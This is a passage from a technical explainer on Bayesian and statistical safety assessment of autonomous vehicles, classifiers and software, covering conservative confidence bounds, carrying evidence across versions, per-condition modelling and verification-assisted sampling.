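At first, the further driving needed to restore the claim after a fatality increases with the length of the record, because a longer record supports a stricter claim, which is harder to restore. It drops sharply when the whole record reaches about 106 billion miles. A vehicle that only just met the goal would have had about twelve fatalities in that distance, so a record with just one is as unlikely for that vehicle as for a nearly perfect one. Beyond this point, the worst-case prior puts its 90% back at ε.

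From there the cost is easy to work out. The fatality divides the odds in favour of the claim by p/ε, and each safe mile multiplies them by about e^(p−ε). The number of miles that restores the odds is therefore

ln(p/ε) / (p − ε)

As the record gets longer, p approaches ε and this expression approaches 1/ε, which is about 9.2 billion miles here. That is the average distance between fatalities for a vehicle that exactly meets its goal. The limit does not depend on the assessor's prior confidence or on the posterior confidence the claim requires.

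The limit is mostly of theoretical interest for road vehicles because it assumes such a long record. It matters more for systems with modest goals. The cart's goal is 10⁻⁴, so its limit is 10,000 miles. If it had one collision after 40,000 miles without any, it would need a little over 9,000 more miles to make up for it.

### What a classifier's log leaves out

Salako and Muhammad distinguish two types of failure that a total failure count combines. The monitor that checks a vehicle's proposed manoeuvres can reject a safe manoeuvre (a false positive) or approve a dangerous one (a false negative). If P and Q are the probabilities of these two errors, the failure probability X is P + Q.

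Many logs don't distinguish necessary braking from unnecessary braking, partly because doing so takes work. When the monitor approves a manoeuvre, engineers can watch what happens next, but when it makes the car brake, they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A safe stop doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the missing events in simulation, so the answer depends on the simulator.

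The missing detail can change the conclusion substantially. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the monitor has P = 10⁻⁶ and Q = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 10⁻⁴. The alternative is a worse monitor with P = Q = 5 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 10⁻³. The monitor then makes 5,000 decisions and gets one wrong.

| What the log records | Probability that X is 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | 98.8% |
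| One false negative | 99.4% |
| One false positive | 62% |

The better monitor hardly ever makes false positives, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is the worse one. If the log doesn't give the type of failure, the result is a weighted average of the results for the two types. A false negative was much more likely, so the average is close to 99.4%, even though the failure may have been a false positive, which is more damaging to the claim.

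In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a single failure can permanently reduce the worst-case confidence in a claim to zero. Suppose the assessor has the usual belief in the engineering goal and is certain only that the sum of the false positive probability P and the false negative probability Q is above some small floor. These beliefs allow a prior in which every monitor that meets the goal has P = 0. Under that prior, one false positive proves that the monitor missed its goal, and no amount of later success can restore confidence in the claim. A single false negative has the same effect under a prior in which every monitor that meets the goal has Q = 0.

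The remedy is a separate floor for each type of error. A good monitor then has some chance, however small, of making a false positive, and the assessor can recover. Recovery may still take a very long time. In Salako and Muhammad's example, both floors are 10⁻¹⁵ and the goal is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as for the vehicles. If the monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. The limit of 1/ε no longer applies. In the worst case, almost all the errors of a monitor that just meets its goal are false negatives, so a false positive is still very surprising however long the record is.

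They conclude that coarse data can give dangerously optimistic results even when the assessor uses them conservatively. But the zero needs careful interpretation, because an assessor who knows that one failure occurred can predict, before opening the detailed log, that the worst-case confidence will fall to zero whether the failure was a false positive or a false negative. No single prior could produce this, because under any one prior the confidence beforehand is an average of the two possible results. It happens only because the worst-case prior is different for each type of failure.

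The figure from the coarse log is a correct worst case for someone who knows only the number of failures, but it is too optimistic as a guarantee of what the detailed log would support. To obtain that guarantee, Salako and Muhammad have the assessor work out the worst case for every breakdown by failure type that fits the count, then report the lowest figure. With two failures of unknown type, there are three breakdowns to check: two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. With no failures, the coarse and detailed logs give the same answer.

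These results, like those for fatalities, apply only while the software and its surroundings stay essentially the same.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the claim. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this may be too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record should still be treated as some evidence.

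Other regulators already judge a new or changed system against an existing one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the American process that clears a new medical device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had expressed these ideas mathematically or worked out their implications.

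The mathematical form needs two unknowns. Let X be the failure probability of the old version and Y that of the new one. Alongside the usual belief about the old version, Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ, the assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse:

Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ

The same model covers a vehicle that moves from one city to another, with X for the first city and Y for the second.

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for φ. The team may have built the new version with better methods, fixed known faults or added a safety monitor. The old record may also come from tests that deliberately included a higher proportion of difficult inputs than real use would. None of these makes φ equal to 1. Bug fixes, for example, sometimes introduce new bugs, so the assessor should look at how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse.

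After n_A failure-free demands on the old version and n_B on the new one, the likelihood is (1 − x)^(n_A) × (1 − y)^(n_B). Zhao and colleagues found the prior that gives the least confidence that Y is at most p. For θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.99, it has three points:

- an 89% probability that both versions are at ε
- a 10% probability that both are just above p
- a 1% probability that the old version is at the floor, p_l, and the new one just above p

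In general, the three probabilities are φ + θ − 1, 1 − θ and 1 − φ. If φ is at most 1 − θ, the first probability drops to zero, and so does the worst-case confidence.

The next table gives the fatality-free miles the new version needs for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as American drivers. The table uses θ = 0.9 and the same ε and p_l as before.

| Fatality-free miles by the old version | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
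|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 500 million | 0 | 0 | 162 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 0 | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, every old mile counts as a new one. Suppose the old version, which had no predecessor, drove the 69 million miles it needed to support the claim. If the assessor has a 1% doubt, the new version must drive another 19 million miles to support the same claim. With a 20% doubt (φ = 0.8), it must drive 177 million (Zhao and colleagues say around 170 million), more than twice what the old version needed.

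An assessor might then ask why they shouldn't assess the new version from scratch. Zhao and colleagues reply that it may be unwise to discard knowledge, and that the comparison isn't like for like. The old version's figure of 69 million miles rested on a 90% prior confidence (θ = 0.9) that it had met the engineering goal. The assessor has no such confidence in the new version, only 80% confidence that it is at least as good as the old one. An assessor who starts again needs fresh evidence to support a θ of 0.9.

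### When a long record counts against the new version

Surprisingly, the bottom rows of the table show that beyond a certain point, more success by the old version increases the testing the new one needs.

For an example at a more realistic scale, suppose the team updates the cart's software, the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, and the other figures are unchanged. The new version needs no test miles if the old one drove 10,000 miles without a collision, but about 9,300 if the old one drove 100,000, also without a collision.

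A cart with an X of 10⁻⁴ has about a 0.005% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a collision, while a cart at the floor of 10⁻⁶ has a 90% chance. The record therefore shows that the old version was far better than its goal. But the worst-case prior contains only one case in which the old version was that good, and in that case the new version is inadequate. The collision-free record raises the probability of that case from 1% to more than 99%.

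Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior under which the new version must be bad if the old one was excellent, and they agree that experience would not normally support it. But the assessor's statements don't rule it out. In the statement about φ, the assessor claims only that the new version is probably no worse overall, so all of the 1% doubt could fall on the cases where the old version was excellent. They advise the assessor to check whether the evidence justifies a further statement that would exclude this prior, or whether the existing statements contain a mistake. If neither is the case, the prior may be an extreme member of a group of reasonable ones, and the assessor can't reject it merely because its conclusion is unwelcome.

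Oddly, the old version's first success can slightly lower the worst-case confidence in the new version. Suppose the assessor has 90% confidence that each version meets its goal and 95% confidence that the new one is no worse than the old. That success then lowers the worst-case confidence in the new one from 90% to 89.5%. Part of the original 90% came from a case in which the old version always fails and the new one meets its goal, and a single success by the old version rules out that case.

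Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove both effects with a stronger statement, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor says that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the true value of X. Learning that the old version was excellent then does not weaken the belief that the new one is at least as good.

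Under this statement, success by the old version can only raise confidence in the new one. As the old version's failure-free record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches the value that the zero-failure formula gives for a single system, with φ in place of θ and n_B in place of n. In that limit, the assessor starts with confidence φ in the new version and can raise it further only by testing that version.

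The stronger statement, unconditional improvement, needs stronger evidence. Suppose records show that systems built by a newer method are usually more reliable than those built by an older one. If a team replaces an old system with one built from scratch by the newer method, the records support only the ordinary statement, because the old system may have been unusually good. Unconditional improvement is a reasonable claim when the new version is the old one with something added. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the cart, the new version should fail only on inputs where the old one also failed. Its failure probability is then no higher, however good the old version was. The remaining doubt is whether the design or the analysis contains a mistake.

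### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor may know the old system well enough to give a full distribution for X. Littlewood and colleagues proved that using this distribution as the prior for Y can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse.

A simple example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the old system's failure probability X is equally likely to be 10⁻² or 10⁻⁵, and the new system passes 1,000 tests. An assessor who uses the old distribution concludes that the higher value is almost impossible, because a system that fails once in a hundred demands would almost never pass all 1,000. The assessor therefore puts the chance of failure on the next demand at about 10⁻⁵.

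But suppose the redesign would have improved a bad system from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ and left a good one unchanged. The new system is then certainly no worse than the old one. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻³ has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so after the tests there is still a 27% probability that the new system has that failure probability. The chance of failure on the next demand is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than 25 times the first assessor's figure, because the redesign that made a bad system safer also made its remaining weakness harder to detect.

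Before any tests, the old system's distribution is a safe choice for the new system, because a system that is no worse can't have a higher average failure probability. It becomes optimistic once it is updated on test results. Littlewood and colleagues give the worst case for an old system whose X follows a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 0.001, and a new system that is certainly no worse. The right-hand column shows the result an assessor would get by using that Beta distribution as the prior for the new system.

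| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand | Using the old system's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00047 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.000083 |
| 100,000 | 0.000026 | 0.0000089 |

The error is small at first and reaches a factor of three after 100,000 tests. It is much smaller than in the invented example because the Beta distribution spreads its probability smoothly.

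When the improvement isn't certain, the doubt has a far larger effect before testing. If the old system's X is known to be 0.001 and the assessor is 90% sure the new system is no worse, the worst-case chance of failure on the first demand is about 0.10. As with a single system, tests soon reduce that figure, but never below 0.001 if the assessor knows only that the old system's X is probably at most 0.001.

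This barrier disappears if the assessor believes the old system may be fault-free. If the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's X is at most 0.001 and 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the worst case after 10,000 successful tests is 0.001. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being fault-free, the worst case after the same tests is about 0.00004.

### Systems that change often

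Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues developed their method with autonomous vehicles in mind, because these change frequently and fully testing every version would be too expensive. Frequent updates also weaken the link to the old record. If each update carries a 1% doubt, then after ten updates the assessor can claim only 90% confidence that the current version is no worse than the first. If the first version drove 69 million fatality-free miles and the later ones very few, the current version would need about 117 million miles of its own by the formula used for the table above, compared with 19 million after a single update.

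The doubt per update is also harder to estimate for a learned system. When programmers fix a fault in conventional software, they can often see which inputs the change affects. Retraining a neural network can make it fail on inputs that it used to handle correctly, so we can't assume that its new failure region lies inside the old one. Retraining alone usually can't justify a claim of unconditional improvement, although adding a separate monitor can.

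A long series of updates with no observed harm proves little when failures are very rare. If an update raised a vehicle's fatality rate tenfold, from 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, and the company replaced it after 10 million miles, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died in that time, so the company would probably count the update as harmless. The evidence for φ therefore has to come from other sources. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated testing in simulators before each release and libraries of regression tests, which check that a new version still handles situations the old one handled. They also suggest that restricting how the system learns might allow an argument that each update is an improvement, but nobody has yet produced such an argument.

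Accidents are a common reason to change software, so failures and updates often come together. The two-variable results don't cover this case because they assume that neither version has failed. Salako and colleagues note that engineers who find a failure in a critical system usually fix it and assess the new version from scratch. They warn that the new assessment may be too optimistic if the engineers ignore what the failure revealed about their original assumptions.

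With its old software, the cart that hit the pallet needs about 6,800 more miles to recover the claim. If the team installs a fix and the assessor again starts from a θ of 0.90, the new version needs only 830 miles. A developer could escape any bad record this way by releasing an update, so the assessor should at least count the collision against the team. Nineteen of the team's 20 earlier carts had clean records, and adding this one makes it 19 out of 21, or about 90%. After the same reduction of five percentage points for doubts about the owners' reports, θ would be about 0.85, and the new version would need about 1,340 miles. Even that is too few if the collision exposed a mistake that the fix did not address, such as a hazard missing from the requirements.

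## Accounting for different operating conditions and kinds of input

The weather can change the factory cart's failure probability as much as a software update can. Suppose the cart grips poorly on wet ground, so that a collision is twenty times as likely in a wet mile as in a dry one. Because the yard is wet much more often in winter, the cart is more likely to collide per mile then than in summer, even if nobody alters it.

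| Ground | Collision probability per mile | Share of miles, summer | Share of miles, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.00005 | 95% | 70% |
| Wet | 0.001 | 5% | 30% |

In summer, X is 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000975, just within the engineering goal of 10⁻⁴. In winter, it is 0.70 × 0.00005 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.000335, more than three times the goal. For any number of conditions,

X = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q_m x_m

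where q_i is the share of demands that occur in condition i and x_i is the failure probability in that condition. This is the sum over inputs that defined X at the start, with the inputs collected into groups.

The total does not show where the collisions happen. In summer, wet ground accounts for 5% of the miles but 51% of the expected collisions. Another cart, with a collision probability of 0.0000975 on any ground, would have the same X in summer but would perform no worse in winter than in summer. A tally of miles and collisions cannot distinguish the two carts.

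A condition that is rare during testing can also hide a much larger problem. For example, a cart might collide once in every 100 wet miles. In summer its X is about 0.00055, so the claim that X is at most 10⁻³ is true, and the cart has a 63% chance of driving 830 summer miles without a collision. In winter its X is about 0.003, three times the claimed bound.

### The critique of single-rate assessment

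Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to any Bayesian assessment, including CBI, that describes a vehicle by one accident rate. He calls such a model a black box because it leaves out the conditions in which the vehicle drove. Crash reports for autonomous vehicles differ markedly with the weather, and a developer could drive most of its test miles on quiet motorways.

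Popov's alternative divides the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions to which the safety claim applies, into separate operating conditions. Each condition has an unknown accident probability per mile and an unknown share of the miles. The assessor gives each accident probability its own Beta prior and gives the shares a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. Its parameters also work like counts. In his main example there are five conditions with parameters 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so the assessor expects the first condition to make up 10% of the miles and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from 100 recorded miles.

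The assessor then uses the test record to update beliefs about each condition's share of miles and its accident probability. Every mile adds one to the count for its condition, whether or not there was an accident. The miles and accidents in a condition also update the accident probability for that condition alone. To estimate the overall accident probability, the assessor multiplies each condition's share by its accident probability, adds the products and averages over the remaining uncertainty.

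In the example, five identical vehicles drive 100 miles each without an accident.

| Condition | Expected share before | Mean accident probability before | Test miles | Expected share after | Mean accident probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0066 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0025 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.0013 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0020 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0019 |
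| 5 | 10% | 0.0025 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0021 |

The accident probability falls in every condition, yet the mean for a randomly chosen mile rises from 0.00229 to 0.00245. This is because the vehicles encountered the most dangerous condition much more often than the assessor expected, which outweighs the evidence from 500 miles without an accident. A black-box model with the same overall prior gives a lower estimate after the test, because it uses only the total miles and the absence of accidents.

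Popov calls his examples contrived. Their accident probabilities are far higher than any acceptable vehicle would have, and he could find no public data that record both miles and accidents by operating condition. The examples show that the effect is possible, but not how large it would be for a real fleet.

### What a defender of CBI can reply

The Bernoulli model, which uses a single accident rate for all miles, still holds when wet miles are far riskier than dry ones, provided that each mile's conditions are drawn independently from one fixed mixture.

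Others have already published this reply. Ladkin and Littlewood list an unchanged distribution of inputs among the requirements for statistical evaluation, and Zhao and colleagues defend treating miles as independent, with a constant accident probability, as a workable approximation. Salako and colleagues published a method for changes in conditions, such as a move to a new city, that uses a separate failure probability for each setting. Popov anticipates the argument about a fixed mixture and answers that similarity between past and future conditions is hard to justify and even harder to enforce. He accepts, however, that the average mixture may be stable for a large fleet.

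Two further replies follow from Popov's figures, though neither is in his paper. If the assessor keeps the shares at their prior values, the 500 safe miles lower the mean accident probability from 0.00229 to 0.00195. The driving therefore suggested that the vehicle was safer than assumed, but also that difficult conditions were more common. Whether the assessor should revise the shares depends on why the vehicles met condition 1 so often. If engineers chose difficult routes on purpose, the test miles are not evidence about the mix of conditions in later use, so they give no reason to raise the accident probability.

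The other reply is that Popov's comparison with CBI contains an error. He reports that after the 500 safe miles, CBI gives 92.6% confidence in an accident probability of at most 0.003, compared with 91.2% from the black-box model with a complete prior. A true worst case could not give more confidence than the complete prior, because that is one of the priors it has to cover. Before the safe miles, his assessor is 82.1% confident that the accident probability is at most 0.003, but his calculation wrongly puts all of that 82.1% at 0.001. In the worst case it lies at 0.003, and the safe miles leave the confidence at 82.1%. That is still above the 76.3% from his own model, which includes the unfavourable change in the shares.

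With two accidents in the 500 miles, Popov finds that the CBI confidence in an accident probability of at most 0.001 falls from 2.8% to about one in a million. He doubts that such an extreme result is useful in practice. Most of the fall comes from the floor of 10⁻⁵, which allows a prior containing an almost perfect vehicle, as in the earlier examples with failures.

Popov acknowledges that his model also depends on a strong assumption, that the accident probabilities in the five conditions are independent. Under this assumption, an assessor would learn nothing about heavy rain from a million safe miles in light rain. But one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions, and a good result in one is usually some evidence about the others. Popov argues informally that using a black-box model is the opposite mistake, because it amounts to updating every condition as if the vehicle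 had driven each mile in all of them. The true degree of dependence is probably somewhere in between, but he leaves to later work how an assessor could justify a particular degree.

None of these replies restores the information lost in a single total. In the example, one of the five vehicles drove 7 miles in condition 1 and another drove 45. If each kept driving in the same mix of conditions, the updated accident probabilities would give them overall rates of about 0.0018 and 0.0032 per mile, although they run the same software. An insurer or a local regulator would want to know about this difference. Popov suggests estimating accident probabilities from the whole fleet, and the share of driving in each condition from each vehicle's own record.

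His model is not conservative in the CBI sense, even though it gave the more pessimistic answer here. It uses one complete prior without checking less favourable ones. If the test vehicles had mostly driven in easy conditions, and the assessor had taken those miles as typical, its answer could have been more optimistic than the black-box model's.

### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

Weather and road type are too coarse as categories for an image classifier, which may label one photograph of a traffic light correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the input space into many small cells. It builds on the 2021 study by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that supplied the definition of a classifier's failure probability. The formula multiplies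 each cell's share by its failure probability and adds the results, as before with operating conditions.

The method draws on research into robustness. A classifier is robust around an image if small changes to the image do not change the label it assigns. Robustness alone does not show that a classifier is reliable, since one that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how often the classifier gives the correct label within a cell.

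In their running example, each input has only two coordinates, both between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a square. Each input belongs to one of two classes. The assessment has four steps.

1. Choose the cell size. Cells should be small enough for all the points in one cell to have the same true label. In the recorded data, the distance between the classes gave a limit of 0.004013, so the researchers used cells with sides of 0.004. This divides the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

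2. Estimate how often operation will produce an input in each cell. The researchers used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump over every recorded point and adds the humps together. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share of future inputs. They estimated the uncertainty in each share by repeating the calculation on resampled data.

3. Estimate the misclassification probability in each cell. The researchers drew random points within the cell, ran the classifier on them and counted wrong labels. Where the cell contained recorded data, those data supplied the correct label. In an empty cell, they took a vote among the classifier's own predictions. If recorded points in one cell had different true labels, they assumed that the classifier was always wrong there.

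4. Combine the cells. The estimate of X is the sum of each cell's share multiplied by its misclassification probability. The uncertainty comes from both factors. If a cell has share s with variance V_s, and misclassification probability m with variance V_m, it adds m²V_s + s²V_m + V_sV_m to the variance of X.

For example, suppose a cell has an estimated share of 0.002 (standard deviation 0.0005) and a misclassification probability of 0.10 (standard deviation 0.02). It contributes 0.0002 to X. Its contribution to the variance is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.000065. More than half of that variance comes from uncertainty about how often the cell will occur, and running the classifier on more points in the cell would not reduce that uncertainty.

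The last step treats all the shares and misclassification probabilities as independent. To get an upper confidence bound, the researchers assume that the estimate of X is normally distributed.

### Experiments with points and images

Dong and colleagues tried the method on the running example and on two more artificial datasets of points, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Error rate on test points | Average misclassification, all cells weighted equally | Estimated X | 97.5% upper bound on X |
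|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the running example, the estimate of X is higher than the equally weighted average because inputs arrive most often near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

The very narrow bounds are hard to reconcile with the test results. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates X, and for the sparse dataset it is almost ten times the upper bound. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the robustness of the classifiers. Another possible cause is the voting in empty cells. If a classifier mislabels every point in such a cell, the wrong label wins the vote and the method records no errors there. The voting relies on the classifier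 doing better than chance in every cell, and the upper bound does not account for the possibility that it doesn't.

Images produce too many cells to handle. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so dividing the brightness of every pixel into only two ranges would give about 10²³⁶ cells, almost all containing meaningless patterns. Dong and colleagues first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. They then estimated the operational profile in this compressed space, using 8 numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

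They then placed a cell around the rebuilt version of each recorded image, so images unlike any in the dataset have no cell. They chose a random sample of these cells and looked for errors in each. To find rare errors, they used a sampling method that calculates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. The work took about 0.4 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.7 seconds for CIFAR-10. The bound includes the uncertainty from choosing only some cells, but treats errors in the estimated shares and misclassification probabilities as negligible.

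For classifiers with ordinary training, the average misclassification rate in the cells was higher than the error rate on test images, the reverse of the result for points. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, raised the CIFAR-10 test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability because the classifier handled small changes better.

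The opposite risk appeared in a detector that a wheeled robot used to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make the detector less reliable overall, even if it becomes more robust.

The right cell size is also uncertain. Large cells may contain images with different true labels, while small ones increase the number of empty cells. The researchers based the size on the smallest distance between differently labelled examples, but a larger dataset may contain a closer pair. The dense set of points needed cells half as wide as the other two sets, and therefore four times as many cells. The shares are also wrong when the recorded images do not follow the operational profile, as is the case with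 most training data.

The method treats cells with conflicting labels cautiously but otherwise combines best estimates, so it does not give a worst case in the CBI sense. Dong and colleagues present it as a source of the prior knowledge that the CBI vehicle study requires. An assessor could use an upper bound from the cells to support a prior statement Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ, but would need to set θ well below the stated 97.5% to allow for the voting, the compression and the assumed profile.

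### Counting missed detections by driving situation

Some of these difficulties disappear if people have already labelled the images and recorded the conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) combine conditions such as weather and time of day into situations, and record successes and failures separately for each. They tested the framework with an object detector, YOLOv12, on road images from the BDD100K dataset. These are the results for people in the images.

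| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The uncertainty column comes from subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) after n observations. The estimated detection probability is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which equals the posterior mean under a uniform prior.

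Someone who saw only the overall figure would not know that the detector missed 17 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. An engineer could respond by collecting more images of those conditions or by keeping the vehicle off the road when they occur. But the figures in the table are not accident probabilities. Herd and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian close to the car counts the same as missing a distant one hidden behind something.

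Recombining the situations according to their frequency left the estimate for people at 65.3% but made the uncertainty 21 times as high as in the pooled record. The increase includes doubt about how often each situation occurs and about the situations with few images.

When the vehicle's situation is uncertain during operation, the framework divides each observation among the possible situations. If the estimated probability is 80% for rain and 20% for dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. This method is simple, but it ignores that a failure is evidence about the weather. Suppose the cart's sensor data make wet and dry ground equally likely when it has a collision. Because collisions are twenty times as likely in the wet, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the ground was wet. The framework would add only half a collision to the wet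 record, so it would underestimate the risk on wet ground.

Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the vehicle misidentifies its situation. They moved some of the clear-day results into the records for snow at night and fog at dawn. The estimates for both became too favourable. In fog, even a small amount of misplaced evidence visibly changed the estimate because the true record was so short.

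The framework is not conservative in the CBI sense. The dataset contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives a detection probability of 33%, all of which comes from the prior. It also reports high uncertainty, so a careful reader would not rely on the 33%, but someone who used it in a larger calculation would be assuming successes that nobody had observed. The problem becomes more common as situations become more specific. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, and most would have little or no data.

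### Proving part of the input space safe

For some conventional programs, engineers can replace much of the sampling with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool called DiSE that divides a program's inputs into regions according to the branches in its code. It tries to prove that all the inputs in a region give the same result, and samples the regions where it can't.

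Their example is a safety monitor that receives a whole number, with each number 10% less likely than the one before. For inputs below 50, the program always gives the safe result, and a single proof covers them all. For inputs of 50 or more, the program may fail, depending on a condition too complicated for the proof software. These inputs make up only 0.57% of the operational profile, so X cannot exceed 0.0057, whatever the condition is.

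To narrow the range further, the tool samples only inputs of 50 or more. If it sampled from the whole profile, only about one run in 176 would reach that region. Restricting the samples this way can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for strict claims. By the 3/p rule, a claim that X is at most 10⁻⁹ requires three billion failure-free runs. If proof covers all but a thousandth of the operational profile, the failure probability in the remaining region can be as high as 10⁻⁶, and three million failure-free runs are enough. If the unproved region makes up less than a billionth of the profile, no runs are needed.

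Like the code inspection described earlier, the proof removes ignorance without changing the program. The inspection only made a serious fault less probable, but the proof rules out every failure in a known share of the profile.

Ray and Thakkar compared three strategies on 126 programs from a collection used in software verification competitions, with an artificial distribution of inputs and up to 2,000 runs each.

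| Strategy | Programs with an exact result | Median half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Proof only | 51 | 0.043 |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.0030 |

The combined method, DiSE, gave a narrower interval than proof alone on 50 programs and a wider one on 5. Compared with sampling alone, it did better on 64 programs and worse on 62. Sampling works well when a program almost never fails and nobody needs an exact answer. DiSE helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small, identifiable region.

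The tool's intervals are classical confidence intervals, so they do not depend on a prior. They are calculated so that the tool may stop sampling whenever the interval is narrow enough. The tool treats regions it has neither proved nor sampled as possibly all correct or all wrong, which is cautious but is not a worst case over priors. The guarantee assumes that the input distribution is known exactly, and Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about that distribution to future work.

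An assessor using CBI could take the proved limit of 0.0057 as a backup bound. If the assessor were 90% confident that X is at most 10⁻⁴, this would reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the first demand from about 0.10 to about 0.00066 (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0057).

The current tool handles only programs that do simple arithmetic on whole numbers, so it could not analyse an image classifier. Dong and colleagues mention that formal verification can sometimes prove that a classifier makes no mistakes in a small region around an image, but such regions are normally smaller than the cells they use. A cautious assessor could assume that the classifier gets every input in the unproved part of each cell wrong.

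### A worst case for each condition

To apply CBI to separate conditions, the assessor has to state a partial prior for each one and search all the joint priors that fit. This search is short for the cart's two conditions. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the collision probability on dry ground is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident of the same for wet ground. The claim to be assessed is that neither probability exceeds 10⁻³, which would keep X at or below 10⁻³ in any weather.

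The assessor has not said whether the two doubts overlap, and the worst case is that they never do. The worst-case prior then assigns 80% probability to the cart just meeting its goal on both surfaces, 10% to its being inadequate only on dry ground, and 10% to its being inadequate only on wet ground. It gives an inadequate cart a collision probability just above 10⁻³ on one surface and near zero on the other, because these values make a clean record as likely as possible.

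After n collision-free miles on each surface, the odds in favour of the claim are about

4 × e^(n(p − 2ε))

where p is 10⁻³ and ε is 10⁻⁴. The goal appears twice because a cart that just meets it could have had a collision on either surface. For 95% confidence, the cart needs about 1,950 miles on dry ground and another 1,950 on wet ground. The original claim needed only 830 miles in total, but it applied to a single mixture of weather.

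The same 3,900 miles would raise the worst-case confidence much less, from 80% to only 84%, if the cart drove them all on dry ground. After 20,000 dry miles, the confidence would fall to 52%. Such a long record without failures suggests that the cart is almost perfect on dry ground, and the worst-case prior allows that only if the cart is inadequate on wet ground.

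## Checking that tests represent later operation

The factory cart's 830 collision-free miles support a claim about its later driving only if that driving is like the driving in the test. The calculation treats each mile as an independent draw from the operational profile, with the same X every time. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) model, and each of its assumptions can be false.

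| Requirement | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The outcome of one demand does not influence the next | A difficult situation lasts for many demands, or a failure corrupts the program's memory |
| X stays constant during the tests | Engineers update the software, or conditions change halfway through |
| Later inputs have the same distribution as test inputs | The system gains new users or moves to a new place |
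| Nobody chooses inputs because the system fails on them | An attacker searches for failing inputs and reuses them |
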